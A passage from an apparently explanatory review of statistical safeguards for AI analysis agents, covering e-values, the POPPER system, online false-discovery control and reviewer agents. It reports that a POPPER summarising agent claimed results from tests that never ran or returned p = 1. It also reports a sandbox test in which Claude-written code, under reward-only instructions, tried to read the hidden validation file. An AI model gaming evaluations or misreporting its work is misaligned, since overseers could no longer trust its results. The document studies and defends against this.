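RADAR's checks compare an operation with the data, so they can miss a scope error, which usually fits the data but not the question. Suppose the country column contains "USA" in 190 rows and "United States" in 10. The filter for "United States" now passes because that value is in the complete list. It returns ten rows, so RADAR doesn't offer a diagnosis for an empty result either. Every check works as designed, but the analysis leaves out 95% of the American patients.

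RADAR's rules for filter values and merges also apply only to SQL. If the agent selects patients in Python, RADAR records the code and its output but can't apply those rules to the selection.

Zhou and colleagues identify two deeper problems. The first is that an agent is often unsure what a column means, but it settles on one interpretation and doesn't pass its uncertainty on to later steps. A query based on a guess then looks the same as one based on knowledge. The second is that the request can be ambiguous. Words such as "growth" and "risk" have several reasonable meanings, and the agent tends to choose the most likely one without asking.

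A harness can catch more scope errors if someone describes the intended population in a form that code can check. If the manager says that about 20 adults came in as emergencies, a gate can stop an analysis that includes 26 patients. Without that information, the agent has to ask. Zhou and colleagues point out that there is no accepted rule for when to ask. The agent has to ask often enough to avoid guessing, without wearing out the person who answers.

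## Testing one hypothesis repeatedly with anytime-valid evidence

Even with the right rows and a suitable test, an agent can produce a false result by testing too often. Suppose the hospital introduces a new admission procedure and wants to know whether it shortens stays. Every week, the agent tests whether that week's patients had shorter stays than the old average, and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05.

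If the procedure makes no difference, each week's test has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one in k weeks is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 23% after 5 weeks and 51% after 14. If the agent instead retests all the patients so far each time, the tests overlap and the errors build up more slowly, but the false positive rate still reaches about 14% after five looks and 19% after ten. An ordinary p-value keeps this rate to at most 5% only if the analyst decides when to stop without looking at the results, whereas an anytime-valid method does so however often the agent looks and whenever it stops.

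### E-values and the right to stop at any time

Most anytime-valid methods use e-values. An e-value measures evidence against a null hypothesis, such as "the procedure makes no difference". It is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains it as the winnings from betting against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if that hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence against it.

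For example, the hospital's agent could pair each new patient with a similar patient from before the change. If the procedure makes no difference, the new patient should have the shorter stay in half of the pairs, ignoring ties. The agent starts with 1 and multiplies by 1.5 whenever the new patient's stay is shorter and by 0.5 whenever it is longer. The two multipliers average 1, so each pair produces a valid e-value. After six shorter stays in a row, the product would be 11.4.

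Suppose the running product has reached 2.25. The next pair will take it to 3.375 or 1.125, which average 2.25. The same is true at every point, so no rule about when to stop can raise the expected value above the original 1. If eᵢ is the e-value from round i and Eᵢ is the product so far, then under the null hypothesis:

mean(Eᵢ given the past) = Eᵢ₋₁ × mean(eᵢ given the past) ≤ Eᵢ₋₁

Markov's inequality turns this into an error rate. A non-negative quantity with a mean of at most 1 can't reach 10 more than a tenth of the time, because those cases alone would push the mean above 1. For any chosen error rate α:

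P(E ≥ 1/α) ≤ α

Ville's inequality extends the limit to the whole history of the product:

P(Eᵢ ≥ 1/α for some i) ≤ α

With α = 0.1, the agent can check after every pair and declare an effect as soon as the product reaches 10. If there is no effect, the chance that it ever declares one is at most 10%.

The limit on false positives doesn't depend on the motives of whoever decides when to stop testing. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) applies this limit in a proposed system for approving drugs. The manufacturer, which profits from approval, decides after each trial whether to run another, and the false approval rate still stays within the limit. The same limit would apply to an agent told to find a significant result, provided that each of its e-values is valid.

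### How POPPER tests a claim

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, applied this method to language-model agents. Their system, POPPER, takes its name from the philosopher Karl Popper. It handles claims that are too broad to test directly, such as "the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", a signalling protein in the immune system. The main null hypothesis is that the gene does not regulate it. POPPER works as follows:

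1. A design agent proposes a test of something the claim would lead one to expect, for example that ZAP70 and interleukin-2 genes are active in the same tissues. The agent sees the p-values of earlier tests and a description of each table, and it criticises and revises its own proposal.
2. A relevance checker, also a language model, scores the proposal from 0.1 to 1. In the published logs, proposals scoring 0.8 went ahead and those scoring 0.6 did not.
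3. An execution agent writes and runs the code, then returns a p-value.
4. Ordinary code converts the p-value to an e-value and multiplies it into the running product.
5. If the product reaches 1/α, POPPER accepts the claim. Otherwise it starts another round, up to a limit of three or five tests.

Huang and colleagues say that the design agent sees row and column names and short descriptions but no raw data. But their prompts include an example row from each table, so the agent is less strictly separated from the data than they describe, although one row out of thousands or millions will rarely matter.

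The conversion formula is e = κp^(κ−1), where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If the null hypothesis is true and p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the mean of e is the integral of κp^(κ−1) from 0 to 1, which is 1. In the logs, a p-value of 1 becomes 0.5, so κ is 0.5 and the formula simplifies to e = 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the product unchanged, and anything larger shrinks it. Because the method allows testing to continue, one test alone needs a p-value of 0.0025 to reach the threshold of 10, whereas an ordinary test with α = 0.1 needs only 0.1.

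The ZAP70 claim took four rounds:

| Test | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Is ZAP70 active in the same tissues as genes in that pathway? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| Do variants that affect ZAP70 activity also affect the pathway? | No result | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Do rare variants of ZAP70 go with related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

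The paper leaves the third result blank, but the final figure is correct only if the failed test counts as p = 1. Skipping the test would have given about 61. This conflicts with the paper's description, in which POPPER records a failed attempt and moves on. In a similar case in the logs, an execution agent couldn't find the genes it needed and returned a default p-value of 1. Counting failures this way is safer because an agent could otherwise drop a disappointing result by calling the test a failure.

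### Who guarantees the assumptions

Huang and colleagues prove that POPPER's Type I error is at most α under three assumptions:

- Implication: if the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every individual test is true as well.
- Sequential validity: when a test's null hypothesis is true, its e-value has a mean of at most 1, given all the data used in earlier rounds.
- Optional stopping: the decision to stop depends only on data already seen.

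Code guarantees the stopping rule, because it compares the product with the threshold and counts the rounds. The other two assumptions depend largely on language models.

A run on the gene LCP2 shows how implication can fail. The first three tests left the product at 0.41. The fourth found that LCP2 was more active in immune tissues than elsewhere, with a p-value of 0.00008, and raised the product to 22.7. But a gene can be active in immune tissue without regulating interleukin-2. The design agent rejected the same test for this reason in a run on another gene, RAB39A, but accepted it for LCP2, where the relevance checker scored it 0.8. The checker's instructions cover the strength of the evidence and its connection to the claim, but not whether the test's null hypothesis must hold when the main one does.

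The execution agent had also printed LCP2's activity in all 54 tissues before deciding which ones to count as immune. The agent that summarised the run reported a "strong correlation" from the first test and significant physical interactions from the second. Both tests had p-values of 1, and the first had never run. The claim about LCP2 was correct, so a score based only on the final answer would not reflect any of these problems.

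Sequential validity is easy to break by reusing data. *POPPER* (Jin, 2025), a set of slides by one of the system's developers, lists "Data is not reused" among the conditions for valid e-values. Yet in a run on the gene GRAP2, all four tests used the same table of gene activity. They checked whether GRAP2 and interleukin-2 were correlated, whether they appeared in the same tissues, whether the correlation survived an adjustment for another gene, and whether it was stronger than for random genes. The product of the e-values reached 20.9, although the tests nearly amounted to measuring one correlation four times. The plain correlation had an e-value of only 2.8.

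*The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) points out that a weighted average of e-values remains valid however the e-values depend on one another. The average of the four GRAP2 values is 2.3, well below 10. The average is valid only if each e-value is valid by itself, which is doubtful if the agent chose later tests after seeing earlier results from the same table.

*Evidence-Gated Research* (Guo, 2026) reports simulations of an automated search for better models. When strongly correlated rows were counted as independent evidence, the chance of wrongly crossing the threshold was 73%. Combining each group of related rows into one observation reduced it to 1.3%. In another simulation, choosing the best of 64 variants and then judging it on the same data raised the false approval rate from 0.05% to 3.8%. The rate stayed below the 5% allowed by the threshold only because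 the test was so conservative to begin with. Judging the chosen variant on new data lowered the rate to 0.06%.

The theorem also assumes that the agents' training was independent of the data. POPPER's biological tables come from well-known public sources, and a language model's training data probably includes papers about them, so independence is hard to guarantee.

Finally, one wrong p-value can decide the outcome, because a single test can multiply the product without limit. In the RAB39A run, the design agent proposed testing whether genetic variants near RAB39A affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. The execution agent instead tested whether they affect the activity of RAB39A itself in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. The p-value was about 3 in 10 trillion, which raised the product to about a million, and POPPER accepted a false claim even though every calculation after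 the wrong test was correct. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) cites this case while arguing that agents should routinely try to refute their own findings.

### Measured error rates

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on findings from published research in six fields and on claims about genes that regulate interleukin-2 or interferon-gamma, another immune protein. They created false claims by shuffling columns of the data. With α = 0.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the results were:

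| Method | Type I error, published findings | Type I error, interleukin-2 | Type I error, interferon-gamma | Power, interleukin-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 0.103 | 0.082 | 0.085 | 0.58 |
| POPPER without the relevance checker | 0.134 | 0.340 | 0.300 | 0.90 |
| POPPER with Fisher's method instead of e-values | 0.311 | 0.264 | 0.173 | 0.80 |
| One agent that reasons and writes code | 0.078 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.01 |

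Fisher's method combines p-values by adding their logarithms, and its error guarantee holds only if the tests are independent and their number doesn't depend on the results. Replacing it with e-values cut the error rate by at least half on all three tasks. The relevance checker had an even larger effect on the interleukin-2 task. The single agent also kept its error rate below 10%, without e-values. On the two gene tasks it did so by accepting almost no hypotheses, but on the published findings it detected 38% of the real effects, compared with 64% for POPPER. POPPER's main advantage over the single agent was therefore higher power, although POPPER still missed 42% of the real effects on the interleukin-2 task.

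Shuffling probably makes false claims easier to reject than they are in practice, because it removes every real association a column had, including misleading ones such as a gene's activity in immune tissue.

The error rate also depended heavily on the model. On the interleukin-2 task it was 0.03 with OpenAI's o1 but 0.78 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. The formula and threshold were the same for both, so the 10% limit evidently relied on the model's ability to meet the assumptions.

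In a comparison with nine computational biologists on 18 interleukin-2 tasks, POPPER worked 9.7 times faster and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests. Jin's slides show that POPPER and the biologists each detected six of nine real effects. On the nine false claims, one side made one error and the other made two. These samples are too small to show that POPPER is as reliable as an expert.

Huang and colleagues also had o1 classify 128 failed runs and checked 30 of its labels by hand. The most common cause was misinterpreting a p-value (36%), followed by choosing an ineffective test (28%) and choosing one that broke the implication assumption (17%). Only one failure was due to invented data or results.

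All these models date from 2024, and no repeat of the experiments with current models appears to have been published. Newer models should choose and run tests better, but GPT-5.4's mistake in the cancer-genetics example from Miao and colleagues is a reason for caution. Converting its p-value to an e-value would have carried the error into the product of e-values. Miao and colleagues have since built a benchmark of 425 tasks that check whether an agent's p-value and conclusion are right. It tests the part of POPPER that the theorem assumes is correct.

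### Promotion tests for trading rules

In finance, an agent can avoid reusing data by waiting for tomorrow's prices. Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?*, describe a protocol called Promote for agents that invent trading rules, watch how they perform and recommend the ones that look profitable. It was new in November 2026 and works like this:

1. Code freezes the rule, including its settings and trading costs, and stores a fingerprint of the whole package.
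2. The rule receives a share π of a fixed lifetime error budget. Its evidence starts at 1, and returns from before this point don't count.
3. After each trading day, code turns the rule's return after costs into a score Y between −1 and 1, and multiplies the evidence by 1 + λY. Here λ is the size of the bet, and the protocol averages the evidence over five sizes chosen in advance.
4. Promote approves the rule when its evidence reaches 1/(απ). Trading can start on the next day at the earliest.

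With λ = 0.2, a score of 0.5 multiplies the evidence by 1.1 and a score of −0.5 multiplies it by 0.9. If the rule's expected score is never positive, the multiplier's expected value is at most 1, so Ville's inequality applies. An edited or restarted rule counts as a new one and needs its own share of the error budget, so an agent can't keep making small changes until one passes. With 24 rules, equal shares and α = 0.05, the threshold for each rule is 480.

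Benhamou and colleagues simulated 3,000 histories for a fixed set of 24 rules, and 3,000 more in which an agent chose about ten candidates as it went along, based on their past scores. No rule was truly profitable. The table shows how often each method approved at least one:

| Method | Fixed set of rules | Agent chooses candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated tests at p < 0.05 | 94.5% | 93.1% |
| Evidence threshold of 20 for every rule | 0.7% | 18.4% |
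| Promote | 0.0% | 1.8% |

With this protection, Promote is slow to detect real gains. In simulations that added a real gain of about 14% a year to one rule, Promote approved the rule 70% of the time, typically after more than nine years of trading days. With a gain of about 10% a year, it approved the rule only 8% of the time. Even a gain of 29% typically took four years to detect.

Frequent checking doesn't explain the delay. A version that checked the same evidence only once, at the end of the period, found the 14% gain slightly less often, in 67% of simulations. But that version also used e-values and the threshold of 480, so the comparison doesn't show how often an ordinary test with a fixed end date would have found the gain.

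On real market data from 2015 to May 2026, Promote approved none of the 24 rules, and the highest evidence for any rule was 1.93. Only two rules had a positive average return, so Promote had few profitable rules to miss. Repeated testing approved one rule in January 2016 that lost 0.9% a year over the whole period.

An approval shows only that a rule was profitable at some point after registration, and the profit may since have disappeared. Benhamou and colleagues suggest that approvals should expire, and that each renewal should require new data and another share of the budget. They also warn that replaying past markets can leak later outcomes into the test if the language model's training data covers those years.

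The hospital could copy this approach by fixing its comparison now and counting only patients admitted later. Many analysis agents, however, get a single file and no new data. Their harness could split the file into batches beforehand and release one for each test, but each test would then have fewer rows and be less likely to detect a real effect.

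## Error budgets across many hypotheses

An anytime-valid method limits false positives when an agent tests one claim repeatedly, but an agent can also test many different claims once each. Suppose the hospital's agent tests 200 possible factors in long stays, such as the ward, the day of admission and each common drug. Only 20 are really linked to long stays, and each test detects a real link 80% of the time. With the usual threshold of 0.05, the agent can expect 16 true discoveries and 9 false ones (5% of the other 180). Each test has a Type I error rate of 5%, but about 36% of the reported discoveries are false.

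The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of reported discoveries that are false. If R is the number of discoveries and V is the number of false ones:

FDR = mean of V / max(R, 1)

The maximum only prevents a division by zero when the agent reports nothing. The Type I error rate of a single test doesn't depend on what else the agent tests, but the FDR describes the whole set of results, so it depends on how many of the claims are true. If 100 of the 200 factors mattered, the same tests would give about 80 true discoveries and 5 false ones, and the FDR would be about 6%. If none mattered, every discovery would be false.

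### Why a batch correction doesn't suit an agent

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is the standard way to control the FDR. For N tests and a target of α, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th smallest with a threshold of α × i/N. The largest p-value at or below its threshold and all smaller p-values count as discoveries.

This requires every p-value at once. An agent usually chooses its next hypothesis after seeing the last result, and may not know how many it will test. It could rerun the procedure after each test, but earlier verdicts would then keep changing. With a target of 0.05, a first p-value of 0.03 might fare like this:

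| p-values so far | Cutoff for 0.03 | Is 0.03 a discovery? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.050 | Yes |
| 0.03, 0.5 | 0.025 | No |
| 0.03, 0.5, 0.001 | 0.033 | Yes |

An agent may design an experiment around the result of its first test before it runs the second, so revising that result later could undermine the experiment. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) reviews methods that avoid such revisions by making a final decision on each hypothesis as it arrives.

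The simplest such method, alpha-spending, gives each test a significance threshold and keeps the sum of the thresholds at or below α. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2016) gives the example of halving the threshold each time. With α = 0.05, the first test gets 0.025 and the tenth about 0.00005, so later tests have almost no chance of yielding a discovery. Alpha-spending limits the chance of making even one false discovery, which is stricter than most exploratory work needs.

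### Earning back the budget

Alpha-investing, which the statisticians Foster and Stine introduced in 2008, lets an agent replenish its budget:

1. The agent starts with a budget no larger than α.
2. Before each test, it chooses a threshold that the budget can pay for.
3. If the p-value is above the threshold, the budget shrinks. A threshold of 0.01 costs 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101.
4. If the p-value is at or below the threshold, the agent declares a discovery and the budget grows by a fixed reward.

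The reward is possible because the target limits false discoveries as a share of all discoveries. With a target of 5%, a list of 20 discoveries can contain one false discovery on average, so each new discovery leaves room for a little more error.

LORD, short for "levels based on recent discovery", is Javanmard and Montanari's version of this idea. It charges for every test, and the price is the threshold itself. A schedule of fractions γ₁, γ₂, γ₃ and so on, which never increase and add up to 1, determines how fast the money goes. LORD spends the initial budget W₀ along this schedule, and starts the schedule again for the reward from each discovery. The threshold for test t is:

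αₜ = W₀ × γₜ + (α − W₀) × (sum of γₜ₋τ over earlier discoveries)

Here τ is the number of the test that produced an earlier discovery, and the reward for each discovery is α − W₀.

This limits the expected number of false discoveries. When there is no effect, a test with threshold αₜ produces a false discovery with probability at most αₜ, so the expected number of false discoveries can't exceed the expected total of the thresholds. In any run, that total is at most the initial budget plus the rewards, W₀ + (α − W₀)R, where R is the number of discoveries. If there is at least one discovery, this is at most αR. The expected number of false discoveries is therefore at most α times the expected number of discoveries, counting a run with no discoveries as if it had one.

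### Five tests under LORD

Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, works through an example in which an agent tries five changes to a model that classifies wines. Each hypothesis is that a change improves the model. The target is 0.05 and the initial budget is 0.005, so each discovery earns 0.045. The schedule begins with γ₁ = 0.05352, γ₂ = 0.01164 and γ₃ = 0.00991, which gives these thresholds for the first three tests:

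- Test 1: 0.005 × 0.05352 = 0.00027
- Test 2: 0.005 × 0.01164 + 0.045 × 0.05352 = 0.00006 + 0.00241 = 0.00247
- Test 3: 0.005 × 0.00991 + 0.045 × 0.01164 = 0.00005 + 0.00052 = 0.00057

Sargsyan chose the p-values to illustrate the method:

| Test | Change to the model | p-value | Threshold | Discovery? | Budget afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allow a curved boundary between classes | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Yes | 0.0497 |
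| 2 | Rescale the inputs | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | No | 0.0473 |
| 3 | Adjust how closely the model fits the data | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Yes | 0.0917 |
| 4 | Try a boundary of another shape | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | No | 0.0888 |
| 5 | Use fewer inputs | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | No | 0.0879 |

The second p-value, about 0.048, would count as significant in an ordinary test, but it fails here because it is 19 times the threshold. This is even after the discovery just before it raised the threshold, which would otherwise have been 0.00006.

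The order of the tests therefore matters. If the agent had tried rescaling first, that test would have failed, and the curved boundary's p-value of 0.00009 would then have missed the threshold of 0.00006. The same evidence would have produced one discovery instead of two. Benjamini-Hochberg finds both in either order, and so does dividing 0.05 by five to get a threshold of 0.01 for every test. LORD is a poor choice when the plan is to run only five tests.

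Robertson and colleagues' case studies show the same weakness on a small set of tests, and a large advantage on a big one. One case is a prostate-cancer trial with results for seven treatments. The other is a database of mouse genetics, with 172,328 tests of whether a gene affects a trait:

| Method | Discoveries among 7 treatments | Discoveries among 172,328 gene tests |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3 | 35,575 |
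| Benjamini-Hochberg, on all results at once | 2 | 12,907 |
| LORD++, which pays larger rewards after the first discovery | 0 | 8,517 |
| Alpha-spending | 1 | 795 |

Nobody knows which of these discoveries are true, so the table shows how permissive each method is, not how accurate.

Earned budgets also have two side effects. After a long run of hypotheses with nothing to find, the budget can be so low that only an extremely small p-value passes, which Robertson and colleagues call "alpha-death". The opposite problem, "piggybacking", occurs when many early discoveries make later thresholds so lenient that false discoveries cluster among the later tests. An agent could cause this by first testing well-known facts, such as that patients in intensive care stay longer. The FDR over the whole list would still be within its limit, but the new findings, the ones the hospital cares about, could be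 much less reliable.

### A program that can't skip the budget

Software that calculates LORD's thresholds has existed for years, but an agent can forget to call it or ignore the answer. Sargsyan built a system that makes the calculation unavoidable. Its central part is a type of program, written in the language Haskell, that carries a record of the budget, the number of tests so far and the times of past discoveries. The only way to test a hypothesis is through one function, which works as follows:

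1. It runs the experiment and receives a p-value.
2. It calculates the threshold from the record, makes the decision and updates the budget, all in one operation.
3. It checks that the test counter has gone up by exactly one, and halts the program if not.

The program never compares a p-value with 0.05, and the language's type checker rejects a program that would run a test without the update.

An error budget requires valid p-values, so the system also doesn't let the agent run the statistical test. Before the language model writes any code, a harness fixes the data flow and leaves gaps for the model to fill, such as a function that improves the classifier. That function receives only the exploration data. Once the improved classifier is final, the harness loads validation rows reserved for that one hypothesis and compares the classifier's error on each row with the baseline's.

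If neither model is better, each difference is equally likely to favour either one. The harness therefore flips the signs of the differences at random and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the result is at least as favourable to the new model as the real result. In 4,000 trials with no real difference, this test gave a p-value below 0.05 in 4.9% of them, compared with 37% for the test it replaced, a t-test on overlapping cross-validation folds.

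That difference changed the result when Sargsyan ran the five wine hypotheses on real data. The old t-test produced three p-values below 0.0001, which all passed LORD's thresholds. With the new test, the smallest p-value was 0.125 and none passed. But Sargsyan notes that rescaling the inputs does help on this dataset, so the stricter system missed a real improvement.

The likely reason is that giving each hypothesis its own validation rows leaves very few rows per test. If the two models differ on only three rows, there are eight possible patterns of signs, so a one-sided p-value can't be lower than 1/8, or 0.125. If each row is scored only as right or wrong, passing the first threshold in that run, 0.00134, would take at least ten rows on which the models differ, all favouring the new model. On a larger artificial dataset, with about 720 validation rows per hypothesis, the system found all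 three real improvements and rejected both useless changes.

### Keeping the validation data out of reach

The model's code can open other files even when it is passed only the exploration data. Sargsyan therefore built a sandbox that runs the code with a restricted view of the computer, in which the validation file doesn't exist. Any programs the code starts have the same view.

To test the sandbox, Sargsyan had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 write code under two sets of instructions, 50 times per set on each of two datasets. Both sets of instructions included the exact location of the validation file. Under ordinary instructions, the code never tried to open it. When the instructions rewarded only validation accuracy and told the model to load any test data it could find, all 99 working programs tried to open the file. All of them succeeded without the sandbox and none inside it.

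This is strong evidence that the barrier works against code written to look in the right place. However, it can't hide public data such as the wine dataset, which code could load from scikit-learn, although none of the programs did.

The main system doesn't yet use the sandbox. In the wine analyses, the validation data stayed separate only because the harness controlled which data it passed to the code. The agent could also define a deliberately weak baseline, which would make almost any change look like a real improvement, and the system doesn't check for this.

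### Fewer false discoveries and fewer true ones

Sargsyan's simulation tested 2,000 hypotheses, 10% of them true, and averaged the results of 100 runs. The first row of counts below follows from the published rates:

| | Fixed threshold of 0.05 | LORD |
|---|---|---|
| True discoveries, out of 200 | About 128 | About 58 |
| Power | 64% | 29% |
| False discovery rate | 41% | 1.1% |

LORD removed nearly all the false discoveries, but also more than half of the true ones. Part of that loss was avoidable, since an FDR of 1.1% is far below the 5% target. The schedule has to last for an unlimited number of tests, and by Sargsyan's figures it spends only 38% of each sum over the first 10,000. A search that ends after 2,000 tests never uses most of the budget. *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) proposes a modification for searches with a known maximum length,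 and Robertson and colleagues report that such versions have higher power. A harness that limits its agent to a set number of tests could use such a version.

The simulation drew its p-values from formulas, so it can't show how an agent would behave. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied real agents that look for patterns in the output of other AI models, such as an image generator drawing too many cats of one colour. When the agents relied on their own judgement, from about 40% to nearly all of the patterns they reported were false, depending on the method. The researchers then reserved half of each agent's queries for fresh statistical tests and applied a batch correction based on e-values. This brought the FDR close to the 10% target, though some tasks exceeded it. It also reduced true discoveries by 36% on average.

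A batch correction was practical there because the agents proposed all their patterns before the tests began and could get new data by querying the model again.

### The machine-checked proof and its conditions

Sargsyan also wrote a proof about LORD in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It has four conditions:

| Condition | How the system tries to meet it | Support |
|---|---|---|
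| When there is no effect, every p-value from 0 to 1 is equally likely | The harness runs the sign-flipping test | An experiment |
| Each threshold depends only on earlier results | The threshold function receives only the record of past tests | The type checker |
| When there is no effect, the p-value is independent of earlier decisions | Every hypothesis has its own validation rows | The design of the harness, with the sandbox still separate |
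| The thresholds stay within the budget | Code calculates them from LORD's formula | A proof for exact numbers, and another that allows for rounding |

For LORD as the system runs it, the machine-checked proof limits the average number of false discoveries divided by the average number of discoveries. This ratio is related to the FDR but can differ widely from it. Suppose half of all searches report one discovery, which is false, and the other half report 99, all true. The average share of false discoveries, which is the FDR, is 50%, but the ratio of the averages is 0.5/50, or 1%. The machine-checked limit on the FDR itself covers only thresholds that don't depend on earlier discoveries, which excludes LORD's rewards. To limit the FDR for the full method, the system relies on Javanmard and Montanari's conventional proof.

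The machine-checked result also assumes that the number of tests was fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover an agent that stops as soon as it has a discovery it likes. According to Robertson and colleagues, LORD++ controls only the ratio of averages at such stopping points, while a variant called supLORD controls the FDR there too.

The other gaps are smaller. The proof requires exactly uniform p-values, but the sign-flipping test can give somewhat larger ones. That should make false discoveries rarer, though the checked proof doesn't cover it. Sargsyan also found a case in which computer rounding pushed a threshold above the budget by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. A second set of machine-checked proofs rules this out for up to 10,000 tests if the schedule leaves a small margin, as the study's settings do. No formal proof connects the two sets. The experiments also used the original Haskell code rather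 than the verified program, although the two produced identical thresholds over 200,000 steps.

The independence condition is the hardest to meet in practice. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) shows that LORD still controls the FDR under one limited form of positive dependence between nearby tests. Javanmard and Montanari offer a stricter version that allows any dependence between p-values. Neither version corrects a p-value that is invalid because the agent chose the hypothesis after seeing results from the same rows. Sargsyan's use of separate rows prevents this problem. A reusable holdout, which adds noise so that many tests can share the same data, is a possible alternative.

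### Scoring every candidate on the same data

Testing each candidate on separate rows of data is impractical when an agent searches for a trading strategy. Five years of daily prices divided among 100 candidates would leave each with fewer than 13 trading days. In *Can a search hold its own bar?*, Gençay (2026) therefore scored every candidate on the same history and required stronger evidence as the search went on.

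In each search, a language model proposed a strategy, code calculated how it would have performed in the past, and the model used the result to propose another, for about 100 candidates. The score was the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns, expressed as a yearly figure. To count as a discovery, a candidate had to beat both the best score so far and this threshold:

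threshold = √V × K(N)

V is the variance of the scores so far and N is the number of candidates. K(N) estimates how many standard deviations above average the luckiest of N worthless strategies would score, about 1.6 for 10 candidates and 2.5 for 100. A search can distort a threshold computed from its own record, so the threshold needs a fixed floor. Gençay's floor sets V to at least 0.12, a value taken from earlier searches, which keeps the threshold at or above 0.55 after 10 candidates and 0.88 after 100. Nine of the searches used the threshold without this floor. At the end of a search, the winner also had to pass the final threshold.

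Gençay ran 53 searches with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, on US shares and on exchange-traded funds. Each search's selected strategy then faced several years of later prices that the search had never used. When a search with the threshold reported nothing, Gençay tested the strategy it would otherwise have selected:

| | With the threshold | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 37 | 16 |
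| Searches that reported no discovery | 36 | 0 |
| Searches that reported a strategy | 1 | 16 |
| Selected strategies whose later Sharpe ratio was distinguishable from zero | 0 | 0 |

The threshold stopped nearly all the agents from presenting a lucky strategy as a discovery, but it didn't lead them to better strategies. The one strategy that passed had a later Sharpe ratio of 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 1.54.

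The threshold can also save money. In three other searches in the table, the agent stopped once the threshold had stayed at or above the best score for three candidates in a row. These searches ended after 8 or 9 candidates and led to the same verdict as a full search with the same model, but cost about $0.10 each instead of $1.80.

Gençay claims no guarantee about the false discovery rate (FDR), because the candidates are far from independent. A hundred candidates behaved like only six to eight separate strategies. Using the full count of 100 makes the threshold stricter than needed to rule out luck, which increases the risk of rejecting a strategy that works.

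The study can't measure the risk that the threshold rejects a strategy that works. The confidence intervals typically extended about 0.9 on either side of the estimate, too wide to distinguish a moderately profitable strategy from a worthless one. In an exploratory set of searches that also used company accounts, strategies selected without the threshold had later Sharpe ratios of up to 0.77, while all three searches that used the threshold reported no strategy. Those three results may have been correct or false rejections. To find out, a researcher would have to plant a strategy known to work and test whether the search reports it, and Gençay's searches included no planted strategy.

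## Reviewer agents

An error budget works only if the p-values it receives are valid. If the hospital's agent runs a correct test on the wrong patients, no threshold will reveal the mistake, and a guard can catch it only if someone foresaw it. Another agent that reads the analysis might notice it.

A reviewer agent is a second agent that inspects the analyst agent's work. It has its own instructions and starts with a fresh conversation, though it may run on the same model. An analyst agent that rechecks its own work is not a reviewer agent, because its conversation still contains the reasoning that led to any mistakes. For example, if it wrongly treated length of stay as information available at admission, it will probably make the same assumption when it rereads its code.

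A reviewer also differs from a judge that only gives a score, because it describes specific problems that the analyst can repair. For example, the comment "the model uses days in hospital, which nobody knows on arrival" identifies what to fix, whereas a score of 0.7 out of 1 does not.

A reviewer agent can be a poor substitute for a fixed guard, which applies a rule that someone wrote in advance. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, asked two models whether database queries broke a US tax rule that limits the deduction for meals to 50%. Each setting had ten queries, five of which broke the rule. Neither model got more than half right, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got half right by rejecting every query, including the valid ones. A short rule in code can make this check exactly, because each receipt has a category. The test was tiny and DAPLab was promoting its own tool for such rules, but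 there is little reason to ask a language model to apply a condition that code can express.

### What a reviewer sees and may do

Whoever builds the harness must decide what the reviewer sees, whether it can rerun the code, whether it may rewrite the analysis or only object, and which model it uses. Each extra kind of material can expose different faults:

| Material | A fault it could expose in the hospital's analysis |
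|---|---|
| Report | The report recommends the model for use on arrival but lists days in hospital as an input |
| Code | The code averages pulse over all 40 patients before the split |
| Full trace (a log of everything the agent did) | The agent compared 30 models on the holdout, but the final code contains only the winner |
| Data | Several rows belong to the same patient |

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) compared verifiers that see different amounts of an agent's work. The tasks were personal errands, such as reviewing someone's subscriptions, and people had labelled 2,586 criteria as met or unmet. Verifiers were scored by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 when a verifier flags every unmet criterion and nothing else. A verifier that saw only the agent's answer scored 0.65. One that could also inspect the resulting files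 and records scored 0.92, and the researchers' own system, which also searches the trace, scored 0.96. These are different systems, so what they could see does not explain all of the difference in scores.

Rerunning the code shows whether it produced the reported numbers, but also repeats any errors in the code. Letting the reviewer rewrite the analysis saves a round of discussion and works even if the analyst would have ignored an objection. However, a mistaken reviewer can then damage a valid analysis unless something checks the new version.

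### A checker that rewrites leaking code

Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *MLE-STAR*, gave a reviewer this power. MLE-STAR is an agent for machine-learning competitions, from some of the researchers behind DS-STAR. It writes a program and then repeatedly refines one part of it at a time. Before running any version, it checks for leakage:

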